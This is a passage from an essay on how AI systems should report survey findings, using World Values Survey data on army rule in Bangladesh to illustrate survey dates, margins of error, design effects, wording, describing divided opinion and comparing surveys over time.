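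Opinion moves much less on most questions. If a share changed by 5 points in twenty years, the same calculation would give a change of 2 points in eight years, which is less than the margin of error of most surveys. A fixed age limit for all figures would therefore be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

### When to warn, replace or withhold

The professional lists require a date but set no age limit for results, so builders need their own rule. That rule should depend first on whether the user is asking about the past or the present. The 1996 survey is the right source for what Bangladeshis thought in 1996, so its age is no reason to withhold it or add a warning.

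For a question about the present, the system should replace an old figure when there is a newer survey of adequate quality that used much the same question with the same population. IRI found in autumn 2025 that 72% of Bangladeshis rated the state of their democracy as very or somewhat good. In August 2026, Dhaka Tribune's *Survey* (2026) reported that 62% viewed it positively in a new IRI survey after the February election. If the wording is the same, the system should give the newer figure, with the fieldwork date from IRI's own report, and use the older one only to describe change. But a small, newer telephone poll of mostly townspeople may be a worse guide to a largely rural country than a good national sample from a few years earlier, in which case the answer can give both.

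If there is no newer survey, the system should report the old figure and decide whether giving its date is enough. It can multiply the average yearly change between past surveys by the age of the latest one, then check whether an error of that size in either direction would change the wording of the answer. Among Bangladeshis with an opinion, the share who called army rule bad fell from 93% in 1996 to 61% in 2018. A 12-point drop from the 2018 figure would make "most" untrue, so the answer needs a warning. The same drop from the 1996 figure would have left a large majority. The answer also needs a warning if there has been a major event related to the question, whatever the result of the calculation. If there is only one past survey, the builder can't calculate a rate of change and has to rely on events and on how quickly opinion has moved on similar questions.

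The warning should be specific, for example, "No newer World Values Survey result is available, and the government has changed since." A general notice that "opinions may have changed" could apply to any survey.

An AI system should leave out a percentage if it cannot establish when the survey took place, whom it covered or what it asked, because users cannot interpret the figure without those details. If opinion on the question moves within weeks, as with a candidate's popularity during a campaign, the system can offer an old figure as history but should not present it as current opinion. The stakes also matter, and the European Survey Research Association (ESRA) advises journalists that politically significant polls should generally appear only if they meet high standards.

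News organisations can be stricter about a poll's age because editors can wait for the next one. The Associated Press stylebook of 2018, as quoted in *For Newsrooms* (2018), makes timely reporting one of the tests a poll must pass before publication. A chatbot that applied such a test to the WVS would have nothing to tell a user about army rule in Bangladesh, even though the survey has an informative result on it.

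If builders put the same warning on every figure to be safe, people may stop reading it, even when it matters. The rule above reduces this problem by giving every figure a date but only some a warning. However, users who get used to warnings may assume that a figure without one is up to date. The date in the sentence is the only protection against that, and it works only if readers notice it.

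## Stating sampling error and the errors it leaves out

A survey's date shows when people held an opinion, but not how precisely the survey measured it. An AI answer can add the margin of error, as long as the system calculates it for the number of people the figure is based on and doesn't present it as the largest possible error.

### Calculating the margin of error

The usual formula applies to a simple random sample, in which chance alone decides who takes part and everyone is equally likely to be picked:

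margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people behind the percentage. The square root is the standard error, roughly how far the results of repeated samples would typically fall from the true share. About 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors. For the 39% of Bangladeshis who favoured army rule in 2018, the calculation is

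1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Sampling alone therefore leaves a range of about 36% to 42%.

A system should take the 1,200 from the survey record rather than assume a typical sample of 1,000, which would give a margin of 3.0 points. Strictly, n should be a little lower than 1,200, because the 39% leaves out people without an opinion. On a neighbouring question in the same survey, about how much say the political system gives people, IHSN counts 55 respondents who didn't know or didn't answer. If the army-rule question had the same number, n would be 1,145 and the margin would still round to 2.8 points.

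Pollsters often publish one margin for a whole survey, calculated for a share of 50%, where the margin is largest. IHSN lists a margin of 2.6 points for the 2002 survey of Bangladesh, which matches this calculation for 1,500 people with 1.96 rounded up to 2. Such a margin is too large for very small shares. The margin for the 6.8% who favoured army rule in 1996 was only 1.4 points.

The formula also gives too small a margin for most national surveys, because they don't use simple random samples. The 2018 survey of Bangladesh used a cluster sample, where interviewers spoke to several people in each selected area. Neighbours often think alike, so ten people from one village reveal less about the country than ten people from ten villages. Weighting also reduces precision, because it counts some people's answers more than others'.

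The design effect is the factor by which clustering and weighting increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the margin grows by the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin for Bangladesh becomes

2.8 × √1.5 ≈ 3.4 points

The design effect of 1.5 is an assumption, which a builder may be able to replace using the sample design and technical reports in IHSN's catalogue. It is not extreme, since *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) estimates that weighting alone should widen the margins of some leading American polls by 30%, which corresponds to a design effect of about 1.7. The paper adds that pollsters often ignore the weights when they calculate margins.

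Design effects can also be very large. GAMAAN's Iranian survey had 16,850 respondents but an effective sample size of 1,498, which implies a design effect of about 11. The margin of error for the 16.1% who favoured army rule would be 0.6 points using the full sample size and 1.9 points using the effective one.

### Claims about part of a population

Users often ask about a smaller group, such as young Muslims in a particular country. The margin for the whole survey doesn't apply to that group, because only its members count towards n. The table shows the margin for a share of 39%.

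| People in the group | Simple random sample | Design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 600 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 150 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 16.6 |

With 150 respondents, a result of 39% is compatible with anything from 31% to 47%, even before allowing for clustering. Just three conditions that each halve the group reduce a sample of 1,200 to 150. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents.

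Clustering can also affect a subgroup more than the country as a whole. If a religious minority lives in only a few of the selected villages, any estimate of its views depends heavily on those places, and a design effect calculated for the whole sample will be too small for that group.

Comparisons need even more caution because both percentages are imprecise. If two age groups have 150 respondents each and support is around 39%, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points. A chatbot that wrote "young people are more favourable to army rule" based on an 8-point gap would be reporting a difference that chance could easily have produced. The difference between two surveys also needs its own margin.

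The database should therefore store the number of respondents next to every subgroup percentage. If the number is missing, the system can't calculate the margin of error and should give only the national figure. If the number is small, the sentence should include it, for example, "Among the 150 respondents under 30, about four in ten favoured army rule."

### What the margin leaves out

A margin of error covers only the chance error that comes from sampling. Statisticians call all the ways a survey result can differ from the truth total survey error. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on the "total margin of error", discusses the uncertainty that remains when coverage, response and measurement are imperfect. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a useful general theory of these other errors is possible, so no formula will give an AI system the full margin.

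Coverage error arises when some people have no chance of being selected, such as people without phones in a telephone survey or residents of the four districts missing from the 1996 survey of Bangladesh. Interviewing more people by the same method reduces the margin of error but leaves coverage error unchanged.

Non-response matters when people who don't take part think differently from those who do. The error is the share of people missing multiplied by the difference between the two groups. IRI's 2019 survey of Bangladesh had a response rate of 67%. If the missing third had differed from the participants by 10 points on some question, the result would have been off by 3.3 points. At a response rate of 10%, the same difference would produce an error of 9 points. Weighting can remove part of the error, but only if the missing people think like participants of the same age, sex and so on.

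Survey records can make non-response look less serious than it was. The IHSN record for 2002 lists non-response of 3 to 5%, but replacing the households that refused filled the sample without revealing their views. The World Database of Happiness gives no non-response rate for the 2018 survey.

Questions can also cause errors. The 2018 survey found 39% in favour of army rule. In the same survey, IHSN's unweighted counts show that 66% of respondents chose 6 or more out of 10 when asked whether an army takeover from an incompetent government was an essential characteristic of democracy. These are different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. But some respondents may have thought the second question asked whether the army should step in, rather than what democracy means. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call this kind of misunderstanding specification error.

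Translation can also cause misunderstanding. For the 2002 survey, a member of the research team translated the English questionnaire, and the team had it translated back into English and tested it before the interviews. This procedure can catch wrong words, but it is less likely to reveal that "army rule" has different associations in a country where people have lived under it.

People may also be afraid to answer frankly, though the direction of the error is often hard to guess. Gallup interviewed Bangladeshis in May 2007, a few months after a military-backed government took power. Lyons reports that 61% called a democratically elected government very important to them and 32% called it essential. The results were nearly identical in 2006, so there is no sign that the change of government made people less willing to favour elections. But the comparison can't rule out that people were cautious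 in both years.

Researchers sometimes get no answer to a sensitive question. Daryani and colleagues found such gaps in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, so an average for "Muslim-majority countries" could leave out the countries where people were least free to discuss the subject. An AI answer should name the countries the figure covers.

In opt-in surveys, people volunteer to take part, so the assumption behind the formula fails. *Reporting the polls* (Louwerse and van Dijk, 2021) describes the online panels behind the major Dutch election polls. The LISS panel recruited from a random sample of addresses, whereas anyone could join the panel of the pollster Peil.nl. Nobody knows how likely a Dutch voter was to end up in the Peil.nl panel, so its sample size can't be used to calculate how far its results might be from the truth. Pollsters often publish a margin anyway,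 calculated as if they had drawn a random sample. An AI system shouldn't calculate its own margin for an opt-in survey, but can say instead that the participants were volunteers.

### How far election polls miss

Elections are one of the few cases in which researchers can compare surveys with the truth. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls came from the last three weeks before each election, and the comparison used the Republican share of the two-party vote. They measured the typical error by squaring the errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

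| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 3.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Expected from random sampling | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average bias shared by an election's polls | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

Across all the polls, the typical error was about 3.5 points, or twice what most published margins implied. Polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before, so late changes of mind are unlikely to explain the error.

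The last row of the table matters for a chatbot that summarises several surveys. Polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, probably because pollsters had trouble reaching the same people and made similar assumptions about who would vote. Averaging the polls does not remove a shared error. Three of the surveys in Bangladesh since 2024 were conducted by telephone, so agreement among them would not show that people without phones felt the same way. A shared error distorts a comparison over time less, because it cancels out if it stays constant.

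The result for elections may not justify doubling the margin on questions about army rule or abortion. Pollsters before an election have to predict who will vote, but those surveying all adults do not, so errors in attitude surveys may be smaller. Presidential polls did better than the others, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout may be easier to predict in those elections. On the other hand, they consider election polls less prone to errors from the question itself, since people know what it means to vote for a candidate. "Fairly good" is much vaguer, and no count of the whole population will show how many Bangladeshis really thought army rule fairly good.

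The American polls also had far lower response rates than IRI's survey in Bangladesh. The finding is good evidence that published margins are too narrow, but it doesn't establish how much wider they should be for other countries and subjects.

### The dispute over reporting the margin

Pollsters disagree about whether to publish a margin of error that leaves out so much. Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* collected their views after the 2020 US election, in which major polls in key states had underestimated Donald Trump's vote. The Associated Press stylebook told journalists to include the margin whenever they covered a poll. But AAPOR, in its review of the 2016 election polls, had already recommended reconsidering how pollsters report and explain the margin.

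Courtney Kennedy, who led that review and directed survey research at the Pew Research Center, called the margin a "fatally flawed metric". She objected that people who read "plus or minus three" assume no other errors exist. Joshua Clinton, who chaired the profession's review of the 2020 polls, wanted to abolish the term and told his students to at least double any margin they saw. The Harris Poll had long avoided the term, and argued in 2007 that margins confuse more people than they enlighten.

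Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School Poll, defended the margin of error because its calculation is simple and transparent and any replacement would probably be less so. Brian Schaffner, a political scientist at Tufts University, suggested that pollsters could consistently publish a doubled margin, but acknowledged that this would only be a rule of thumb.

Pollsters also have a commercial reason not to report more uncertainty than their competitors. Franklin's first press release gave the margin for the gap between two candidates, which is roughly double the margin for one candidate's share. The Washington Post then said his poll had "an unusually large margin of error", although he had only calculated a different quantity. A chatbot could make the same mistake if it compared margins from several pollsters. It should calculate them all the same way or leave them out of the comparison.

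Kennedy's objection is a good reason not to attach "plus or minus 3" to every percentage in an AI answer. The margin can usually go in the linked details, but it belongs in the sentence when it could change the reader's conclusion, as with a small subgroup or a share close to half. If a survey of 1,200 people finds 52% in favour, "most people support it" is too strong, because the true share could be 49% from sampling error alone.

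A builder can check a claim against the doubled margin without printing the margin. For Bangladesh in 2018, doubling gives a range of about 33% to 45% support for army rule. Supporters would still be a large minority at either end, so an answer can describe them that way. When an answer does include a margin, it can add "counting sampling error only", which partly meets Kennedy's objection.

### Choosing words and digits

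The same result can be put in several ways, each of which suggests a different degree of precision.

| Wording | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "39%, plus or minus 3 points" | Gives the estimate and its sampling error | Readers may take 3 points as the largest possible error |
| "Between 36% and 42%" | Nobody can repeat the figure without the uncertainty | Looks like a firm limit and hides the best estimate |
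| "About four in ten" | Short and suitably approximate | Too coarse for small changes |
| "39%" | Easy to check against the survey | Doesn't show any uncertainty |
| "39.0%" | Useful in calculations | The decimal suggests precision the survey lacks |

Louwerse and van Dijk provide the best evidence for reporting ranges. They studied how Dutch newspapers and news websites covered polls in the five weeks before the elections of 2010, 2012 and 2017. Some pollsters published exact figures and gave the margin of error in a note or not at all. Peilingwijzer, a polling average, gave a range for each party in its headline figures, such as 11 to 15 seats.

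When the pollster gave the headline figures as ranges, the estimated probability that a news report mentioned the uncertainty was 74%. It was 7% when the pollster gave an ordinary margin of error and 6% when it gave none, so stating the margin made almost no difference. Journalists who had ranges were also more often right about whether one party was really ahead of another. Overall, 43% of such claims were wrong once sampling error was taken into account.

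Ranges did not clearly improve reports of change over time, where 65% of the claims were wrong. When a party's range moved from 19–23 seats to 20–24, journalists would write that it had gained a seat.

The study can't show that the ranges caused the better reporting. Louwerse and van Dijk acknowledge that careful journalists may have preferred polls that published ranges. The ranges also came from a single source, Peilingwijzer, which emphasises trends and uncertainty, so its other features may have contributed. Louwerse himself runs Peilingwijzer, a non-commercial academic project.

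A builder could apply the idea by storing "39% (36–42%)" in one field, so that the language model always receives the range with the percentage. Nobody in these studies tested whether a model would then include the range in its answer, or whether the range would change how much readers trust the answer. The builder can't rely on news stories for the margin of error, because only about a quarter of news reports on polls included it, according to Louwerse and van Dijk's summary of earlier studies from several countries.

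For most answers about Bangladesh, "about four in ten" or "39%" is enough. "About four in ten" is easier to understand from a voice assistant, and "39%" is better when a user wants to compare surveys. Decimals should stay in the database, because a survey would need about 3.7 million respondents to bring the margin of error for 39% down to 0.05 points, the precision that "39.0%" implies. Even a whole percentage is more precise than a sample of 1,200 can justify, but rounding further would make the figure harder to match with its source.

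The system should keep the decimals until the last step, because adding rounded shares can give the wrong total. It should also accept shares that add up to slightly more or less than 100%, because rejecting them would discard correct results. The four shares that Saha and colleagues give for 2018 add up to 100.1%, and IRI's figures for whether Bangladesh was heading in the right direction in 2019 add up to 99%.

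Rounding can also make two different results look the same. In 2018, 39.0% called army rule fairly or very good, and 38.9% called it very bad. Both round to 39%, so a program that checked only the number would accept the claim "39% of Bangladeshis opposed army rule", although 61% of those with an opinion called it bad. The program also has to check which answer options the percentage covers.

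## Showing that a population is divided

A percentage can have the right date and an accurate margin of error and still mislead if the answer mentions only one side. "Most people in Bangladesh believe army rule is bad" was true in 2018, when 61% of those with an opinion called it bad, but it would also have been true if 99% had. Giving both sides' shares is the simplest way to show the disagreement. Some answers also need to report how extreme people's views were, how many people had no opinion, or how groups within the country differed.

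### "Most people" and the most common answer

"Most" should mean more than half, but a writer can easily use it for the most common answer, even when far fewer than half of people gave it. In 2010 the ISSP asked people in France whether society worried too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. The most common answer was "agree", at 30.0%. Another 16.5% strongly agreed, for a total of 46.5%, so "most French people agreed" would have been false. Even Saha and colleagues, who warn against relying on the most common answer, asked a model how much "most people" agree or disagree when they wanted it to pick the most common option for this question.

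The most common answer is also a poor sign of change. It stayed the same, as in Bangladesh, in 68.2% of the pairs of surveys in which opinion had shifted, and it changed in 8.5% of the pairs in which opinion was stable. The full response distribution avoids both errors, but four or five percentages are hard to follow in a sentence. A practical compromise is to give the two sides' shares in the answer and put the full distribution in a small table or behind the link.

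### What disappears when four options become two

Reporting 39% in favour of army rule and 61% against is a sensible summary of the 2018 survey, but it depends on where the writer splits the scale. A writer who split it between "fairly bad" and "very bad" could say just as correctly that 61% of Bangladeshis with an opinion stopped short of calling army rule very bad, which would make the country look fairly relaxed about army rule rather than opposed to it.

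The two-way split also hides how much the sides differed in strength of feeling. In 2018, 38.9% chose "very bad" and only 13.1% "very good". Supporters slightly outnumbered opponents in the milder options, by 25.9% to 22.2%. Between 1996 and 2018, the share of supporters who chose "very good" over "fairly good" rose from 15% to 34%, while the share of opponents who chose "very bad" fell from 75% to 64%.

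An answer could briefly add, "39% called army rule a good way to govern and 61% a bad one, including 39% who called it very bad." It should keep the survey's terms. Saying "39% strongly oppose army rule" would go slightly beyond the data, because "very bad" is a judgement of army rule and doesn't show how much the subject matters to the person.

### People without an opinion

Leaving out "don't know" answers can make a population look more united than it was. The table uses IHSN's unweighted counts for 1996 and 2002.

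| Army rule in Bangladesh | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, among those who chose an option | 6.8% | 19.0% |
| Bad, among those who chose an option | 93.2% | 81.0% |
| Good, among all respondents | 5.6% | 17.2% |
| Bad, among all respondents | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| "Don't know" | 17.6% | 9.7% |

When undecided respondents are excluded, opposition seems to have fallen by 12 points in six years. Among all respondents it fell by less than 4, while support rose by about 12 points either way. Most of the rise in support was therefore matched by a fall in "don't know" answers, not in opposition. The surveys interviewed different people, so they can't show whether undecided Bangladeshis became supporters. But a chatbot that reported only the first two rows would give its user the impression that many opponents had changed their minds.

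The effect is even larger on questions that people find hard to answer. The 1996 survey also asked what Bangladesh's political system would be like in ten years, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 10 (very good). According to IHSN's *Where on this scale would you put the political system*, 598 people chose 8 or more, and 601 said they didn't know. "Nearly two thirds expected a good political system" is correct for those who answered, but it leaves out an undecided group as large as the optimistic one. IHSN's *Having experts, not government, make decisions* (2021) shows that 426 of the 1,525 respondents gave no valid answer when asked whether experts should make decisions instead of the government.

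Even these shares may understate how many people had no firm view. The World Values Survey's wave 7 questionnaire instructs interviewers not to read out "don't know" and to record it only if the respondent mentions it. Someone with no opinion may therefore pick "fairly bad" because the interviewer read it out. Some people who say "don't know" may also have an opinion they prefer not to share, so an answer should report that 18% "said they didn't know", not that 18% "had no view".

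A program also has to separate people who didn't know from people who weren't asked. IHSN's *Having the army rule* (2021) covers all the countries in WVS wave 4 and lists 4,899 "don't know" answers among 60,045 people, or 8.2%. But interviewers didn't ask 5,701 of those people the question, and 9.0% of the rest answered "don't know".

A simple rule is to mention the undecided whenever they outnumber the smaller side. In 1996 there were three undecided people for every supporter of army rule, so an answer about that year should mention them. In 2002 supporters outnumbered the undecided, so the answer can leave the figure for the undecided to the linked source unless it compares the two years.

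### Generic statements

Pollsters also make generic statements, which don't give the share of people who hold a view. Lyons concluded from Gallup's May 2007 interviews in Bangladesh that citizens "do not support a return of military rule". Five years earlier, 19% of Bangladeshis with an opinion had told WVS interviewers that army rule was a good way to govern.

There is some evidence on how people interpret generic statements, though it comes from science reporting. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in those fields. They also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 50 runs each.

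Each conclusion came in three forms. The generic form was a plain present-tense statement, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The past-tense form described what statins had done, and the hedged form added "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw six conclusions in each form and rated them on five-point scales. One scale was for how widely the conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and another was for how credible it was.

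Across all participants, including the models, the past tense lowered the rating for reach by 0.36 points compared with the generic form, and hedging by 0.30. The past tense made conclusions very slightly more credible (by 0.05 points), while hedging made them less credible (by 0.14). So a writer who replaces a generic with a past-tense report need not expect to lose credibility.

The groups also differed in how they rated the generic statements. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

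| Ratings of generic statements, compared with laypeople | Reach | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The scientists who knew the field interpreted the statements most narrowly, and the models interpreted them most broadly. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized finding. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 26 of 50 runs, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use, while DeepSeek picked it in only two. Builders therefore can't rely on every model to avoid generics without being told to.

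One result weakens the earlier advice to put survey figures in the past tense. Changing from generic to past tense affected laypeople's ratings much less than psychologists', by 0.49 points, and laypeople still applied past-tense conclusions quite widely. The past tense shows when people held a view but apparently does little to show how many held it, so the sentence also needs a number.

The experiment tested scientific conclusions, not reports of opinion. Readers may well treat "Bangladeshis oppose army rule" differently from a claim about statins, because they know that people disagree about politics. All the participants were in effect judging text without its context, and the human sample was Western. The ratings also combine how broad a sentence sounds with how broadly the reader believes it applies. None of the three forms contained a percentage, but Peters and colleagues cite a study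 by Clelland and Haigh (2025) in which readers judged generics to apply more widely than quantified claims. That comparison is closer to the choice a chatbot faces.

Peters and colleagues report that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found language models also replaced qualified claims with generic ones when summarising scientific texts. The rate for scientific papers doesn't show how often models do the same to survey percentages. The check on the finished sentence can still catch the problem, because the software can return a sentence to the model if its subject is a whole group and it contains no share or quantity word.

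### Averages, charts and the spread of opinion

An average hides disagreement more thoroughly than a two-way split does. QoG lists the army-rule question as a "continuous" variable running from 1 for "very bad" to 4 for "very good", which could lead someone to calculate a mean. For Bangladesh in 2018 the mean is 2.13, close to "fairly bad", but only 22% chose that answer. The mean would be exactly the same if 87% had said "fairly bad" and 13% "fairly good", with nobody at either extreme.

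Adding a margin of error can make this worse. The usual formula gives 2.13 plus or minus 0.06, a range so narrow that it looks like agreement. But the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers were, is 1.07 on a scale only three points long.

Readers can mistake a precise average for agreement among people. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared charts that showed the uncertainty of an average with charts that showed the variation in individual outcomes. People who saw the first kind underestimated how much individual outcomes varied, overestimated the treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for the treatment.

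Charts that hide the variation within groups can similarly affect how readers view the people in those groups. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, ran four experiments with charts of unequal social outcomes. Some designs, such as bar charts, hid the variation, while others, such as plots with a dot for every person, emphasised it. When the variation was hidden, participants agreed more with explanations that attributed the gap to the group members themselves rather than to outside circumstances. Holder and Xiong regard this as a form of stereotyping.

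Both studies tested charts rather than sentences, but a sentence can hide variation in the same way. Suppose 44% of villagers and 30% of townspeople in some country favour army rule. "Villagers are more favourable to army rule than townspeople" is correct but may leave readers thinking that villagers support it. "Majorities of both villagers and townspeople opposed army rule, though support was higher in villages (44%) than in towns (30%)" shows that each group was split and that their views overlapped a good deal.

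If a chatbot can draw charts, a single bar divided into the four answer options is better than a mean with an error bar. In text, the chatbot should give shares of people instead of average scores. It should never introduce a margin of error with words such as "opinion ranged from 36% to 42%", which present uncertainty in the estimate as variation in public opinion.

### A test for "divided"

The word "divided" needs a rule, or a model will use it wherever the topic sounds controversial. One workable rule is to call a view divided if the smaller side has at least 30% of everyone asked, with "don't know" and neutral answers included in the total but counted towards neither side. If subtracting twice the margin of error from the smaller side's share would put it below 30%, the answer should give the two shares and leave out the word "divided".

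The next table applies the rule to counts from IHSN, including those for the same army-rule question in the United States in 2017. For army rule in Bangladesh in 2018, the table uses an assumed count of 55 respondents out of 1,200 with no opinion, the same number as on a neighbouring question.

| Question | Smaller side | Larger side | Suitable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army rule, Bangladesh 1996 | 5.6% good | 76.8% bad | Large majority against, many undecided |
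| Army rule, Bangladesh 2002 | 17.2% good | 73.1% bad | Majority against, about one in six in favour |
| Army rule, United States 2017 | 18.5% good | 78.9% bad | Majority against, nearly one in five in favour |
| Army rule, Bangladesh 2018 | about 37% good | about 58% bad | Divided, with a majority against |
| Confidence in the armed forces, Bangladesh 2018 | 9.5% not confident | 90.1% confident | Large majority confident |

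The 2018 result on army rule passes even with a doubled margin, which would leave support at about 32%.

The 30% line is a convention. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) offers slight support for it. The study also measured division by the share on the smaller side, in 135 personal dilemmas that Reddit users had judged. When the smaller side had less than about 30%, the larger side was usually also more certain. Closer to an even split, either side could be the more certain one. Reddit users are not a national sample, but the exact line matters little here because any threshold from 19% to 37% would sort the five results the same way. The main use of a fixed line is to keep answers consistent. Among people with an opinion, support for army rule was 19.0% both in Bangladesh in 2002 and in the United States in 2017, so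 a chatbot that called one country divided and the other united would be reporting its own assumptions.

"Polarised" needs a stricter condition, because it suggests that people's views are far apart. If 45% chose "fairly good" and 45% "fairly bad", the population would be divided but not polarised. A builder could reserve the word for cases in which a sizeable share of people also chose the extreme option on each side. Bangladesh in 2018 would hardly qualify, because only 13% chose the favourable extreme.

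Presenting both sides can make lopsided opinion look contested. "Some Bangladeshis favour army rule, while others oppose it" would have been accurate in 1996, even though opponents outnumbered supporters by almost fourteen to one. The risk is greatest when a chatbot is told to be balanced and gives each side a paragraph of equal length. It can avoid most of this problem by putting the larger side first, giving a figure for each side and using "divided" only for results that pass the test.

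Information about a split can influence what readers themselves think. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 2,159 people judged two of the dilemmas each, and some then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed with them. In that group, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no such information. Confidence also rose more often, in 25.9% of the cases where it still could, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Judgments were more likely to weaken when more people disagreed with them. The dilemmas were disputes about families, money and work, and the percentages were real, so the study doesn't show how an exaggerated split would affect views on politics. But it gives some reason to treat a false impression of controversy as more than a flaw of style.

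### Minorities with a settled view

The other objection is that a national figure can hide a community that is barely divided. Suppose 39% of a country favours army rule. Every community might be split in that proportion, or a minority making up 9% of the population might be 90% in favour while support among everyone else is 34%. Calling the country "divided" would describe the second case badly, because most of the minority agrees. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their national distributions can conceal such differences between regions and communities.

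The system should therefore check the available subgroups before it writes about the whole country. In a sample of 1,200, the imaginary minority would have about 108 members. That is too few for a precise estimate, but sampling error alone could not plausibly explain a 56-point gap. The answer could add, "Support was much higher among this minority, at about nine in ten of the 108 interviewed." If those interviewed all came from a handful of villages, the system should mention that or leave the figure out.

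Published tables often don't allow this check. For Armenia, the World Values Survey (2022) gives results for men, women and three age groups, with the number of respondents in each, but not for religious communities. A builder who wants results by religious community has to calculate them from the data file. Age groups also differ in ways other than age. Among the 257 Armenians under 30, 40.6% lived in villages, compared with 34.1% of those aged 50 or over, so a difference between young and old may be partly due to whether they live in a village or a city.

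If the survey didn't record who belonged to the group, or included too few of its members, the answer can still state that the national figure doesn't show whether communities differ. It shouldn't present the national percentage as the group's view. If a user asks what Bangladeshi Hindus think of army rule, the 39% figure for the whole country describes the wrong population, even if it is reported accurately.

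## Describing the direction of change

Users often want to know whether a population has become more or less favourable to something. To answer, a system has to compare at least two surveys, each with its own sampling error and method. It should check that the surveys measured the same thing, then calculate the margin of error for the difference, before choosing a verb to describe the change.

### Checking that two surveys are comparable

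A difference between two percentages shows a change of opinion only if the surveys used the same question and answer options, covered the same population, and interviewed people in much the same way. For example, 6.8% of Bangladeshis favoured army rule in 1996, and support on the same question later rose to 39%. A chatbot would report a nearly tenfold rise if it instead compared the 6.8% with the 66% who, by IHSN's counts, chose 6 or more out of 10 on the 2018 question about army takeovers.

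American polls on immigration show how often this can happen. In *Excess Media Volatility*, Guenther compared the polls cited in news articles between 2000 and 2025 with Gallup's long-running question on whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. Guenther calculated the share of non-neutral answers that were on the restrictive side. The majority switched sides between consecutive results 8% of the time in Gallup's series and 45% of the time in the news articles. A reader who took every poll in the articles as a measure of the same attitude would think Americans kept changing their minds.

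That contrast exaggerates how much the cited polls varied. Those polls averaged 51%, so a small change was enough to cross 50%, while Gallup's results averaged 66%. The standard deviation across articles was only 1.5 times Gallup's. Guenther had an AI system collect and process the 704 articles, checked some of its output, and calls the analysis a proof of concept.

The explanation is still convincing. Only 10% of the cited polls used a neutral, repeated question about immigration levels or enforcement, and those polls came close to Gallup's in average (62%) and variation (1.1 times). Most of the others were about particular policies, such as a border wall. Also, 86% of the cited polls had no middle option, which 35 to 40% of Americans choose when Gallup offers it. If a pollster drops that option, support and opposition can both appear to grow without anyone changing their mind.

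Two pollsters can get different results at the same time. Pew and the New York Times surveyed American voters over almost exactly the same period. Weekend Reading's *Why Polling Is Opinion Journalism, In One Chart* presents the two surveys as if they came from April and September, and groups of voters seem to have moved sharply in between. A system should therefore compare results from a single pollster where possible, and otherwise name both pollsters.

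Even a long-running survey changes in small ways. Daryani and colleagues found changes in two of the ten World Values Survey items they used. The second answer to the happiness question was "quite happy" in wave 4 and "rather happy" afterwards. The other item asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. The list had ten qualities in waves 4 and 5 and eleven in waves 6 and 7, with "good manners" at the top in wave 7. Because the limit stayed at five, a new quality can take choices away from the others, so a fall in the share choosing "obedience" might come partly from the longer list.

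The question about army rule in Bangladesh had the same four options in both surveys, but the samples differed. The 1996 survey included too many townspeople, and the 2002 survey favoured heads of household. A builder can sometimes work out whether such a difference could explain the change. Townspeople made up 36% of the 1996 sample. If every supporter of army rule had lived in a village, and villagers and townspeople were equally likely to give an opinion, support among villagers would have been 6.8 ÷ 0.64, or about 10.6%, so the surplus of townspeople can't explain a rise to 39%.

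### Calculating the margin for a difference

Both surveys contain sampling error, so the difference between them is less precise than either result alone. For two independent simple random samples, the formula is

margin for the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people behind them. Suppose support is 48% in one survey and 51% in the next, with 1,000 respondents each:

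1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 1,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.044

The margin of error for the difference between the two surveys is 4.4 points, so a rise of 3 points is not a clear change. In the pollster's report, a chatbot would find each survey's own margin, which is 3.1 points. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, warns that the two margins differ and that almost all polls publish only the margin for a single result.

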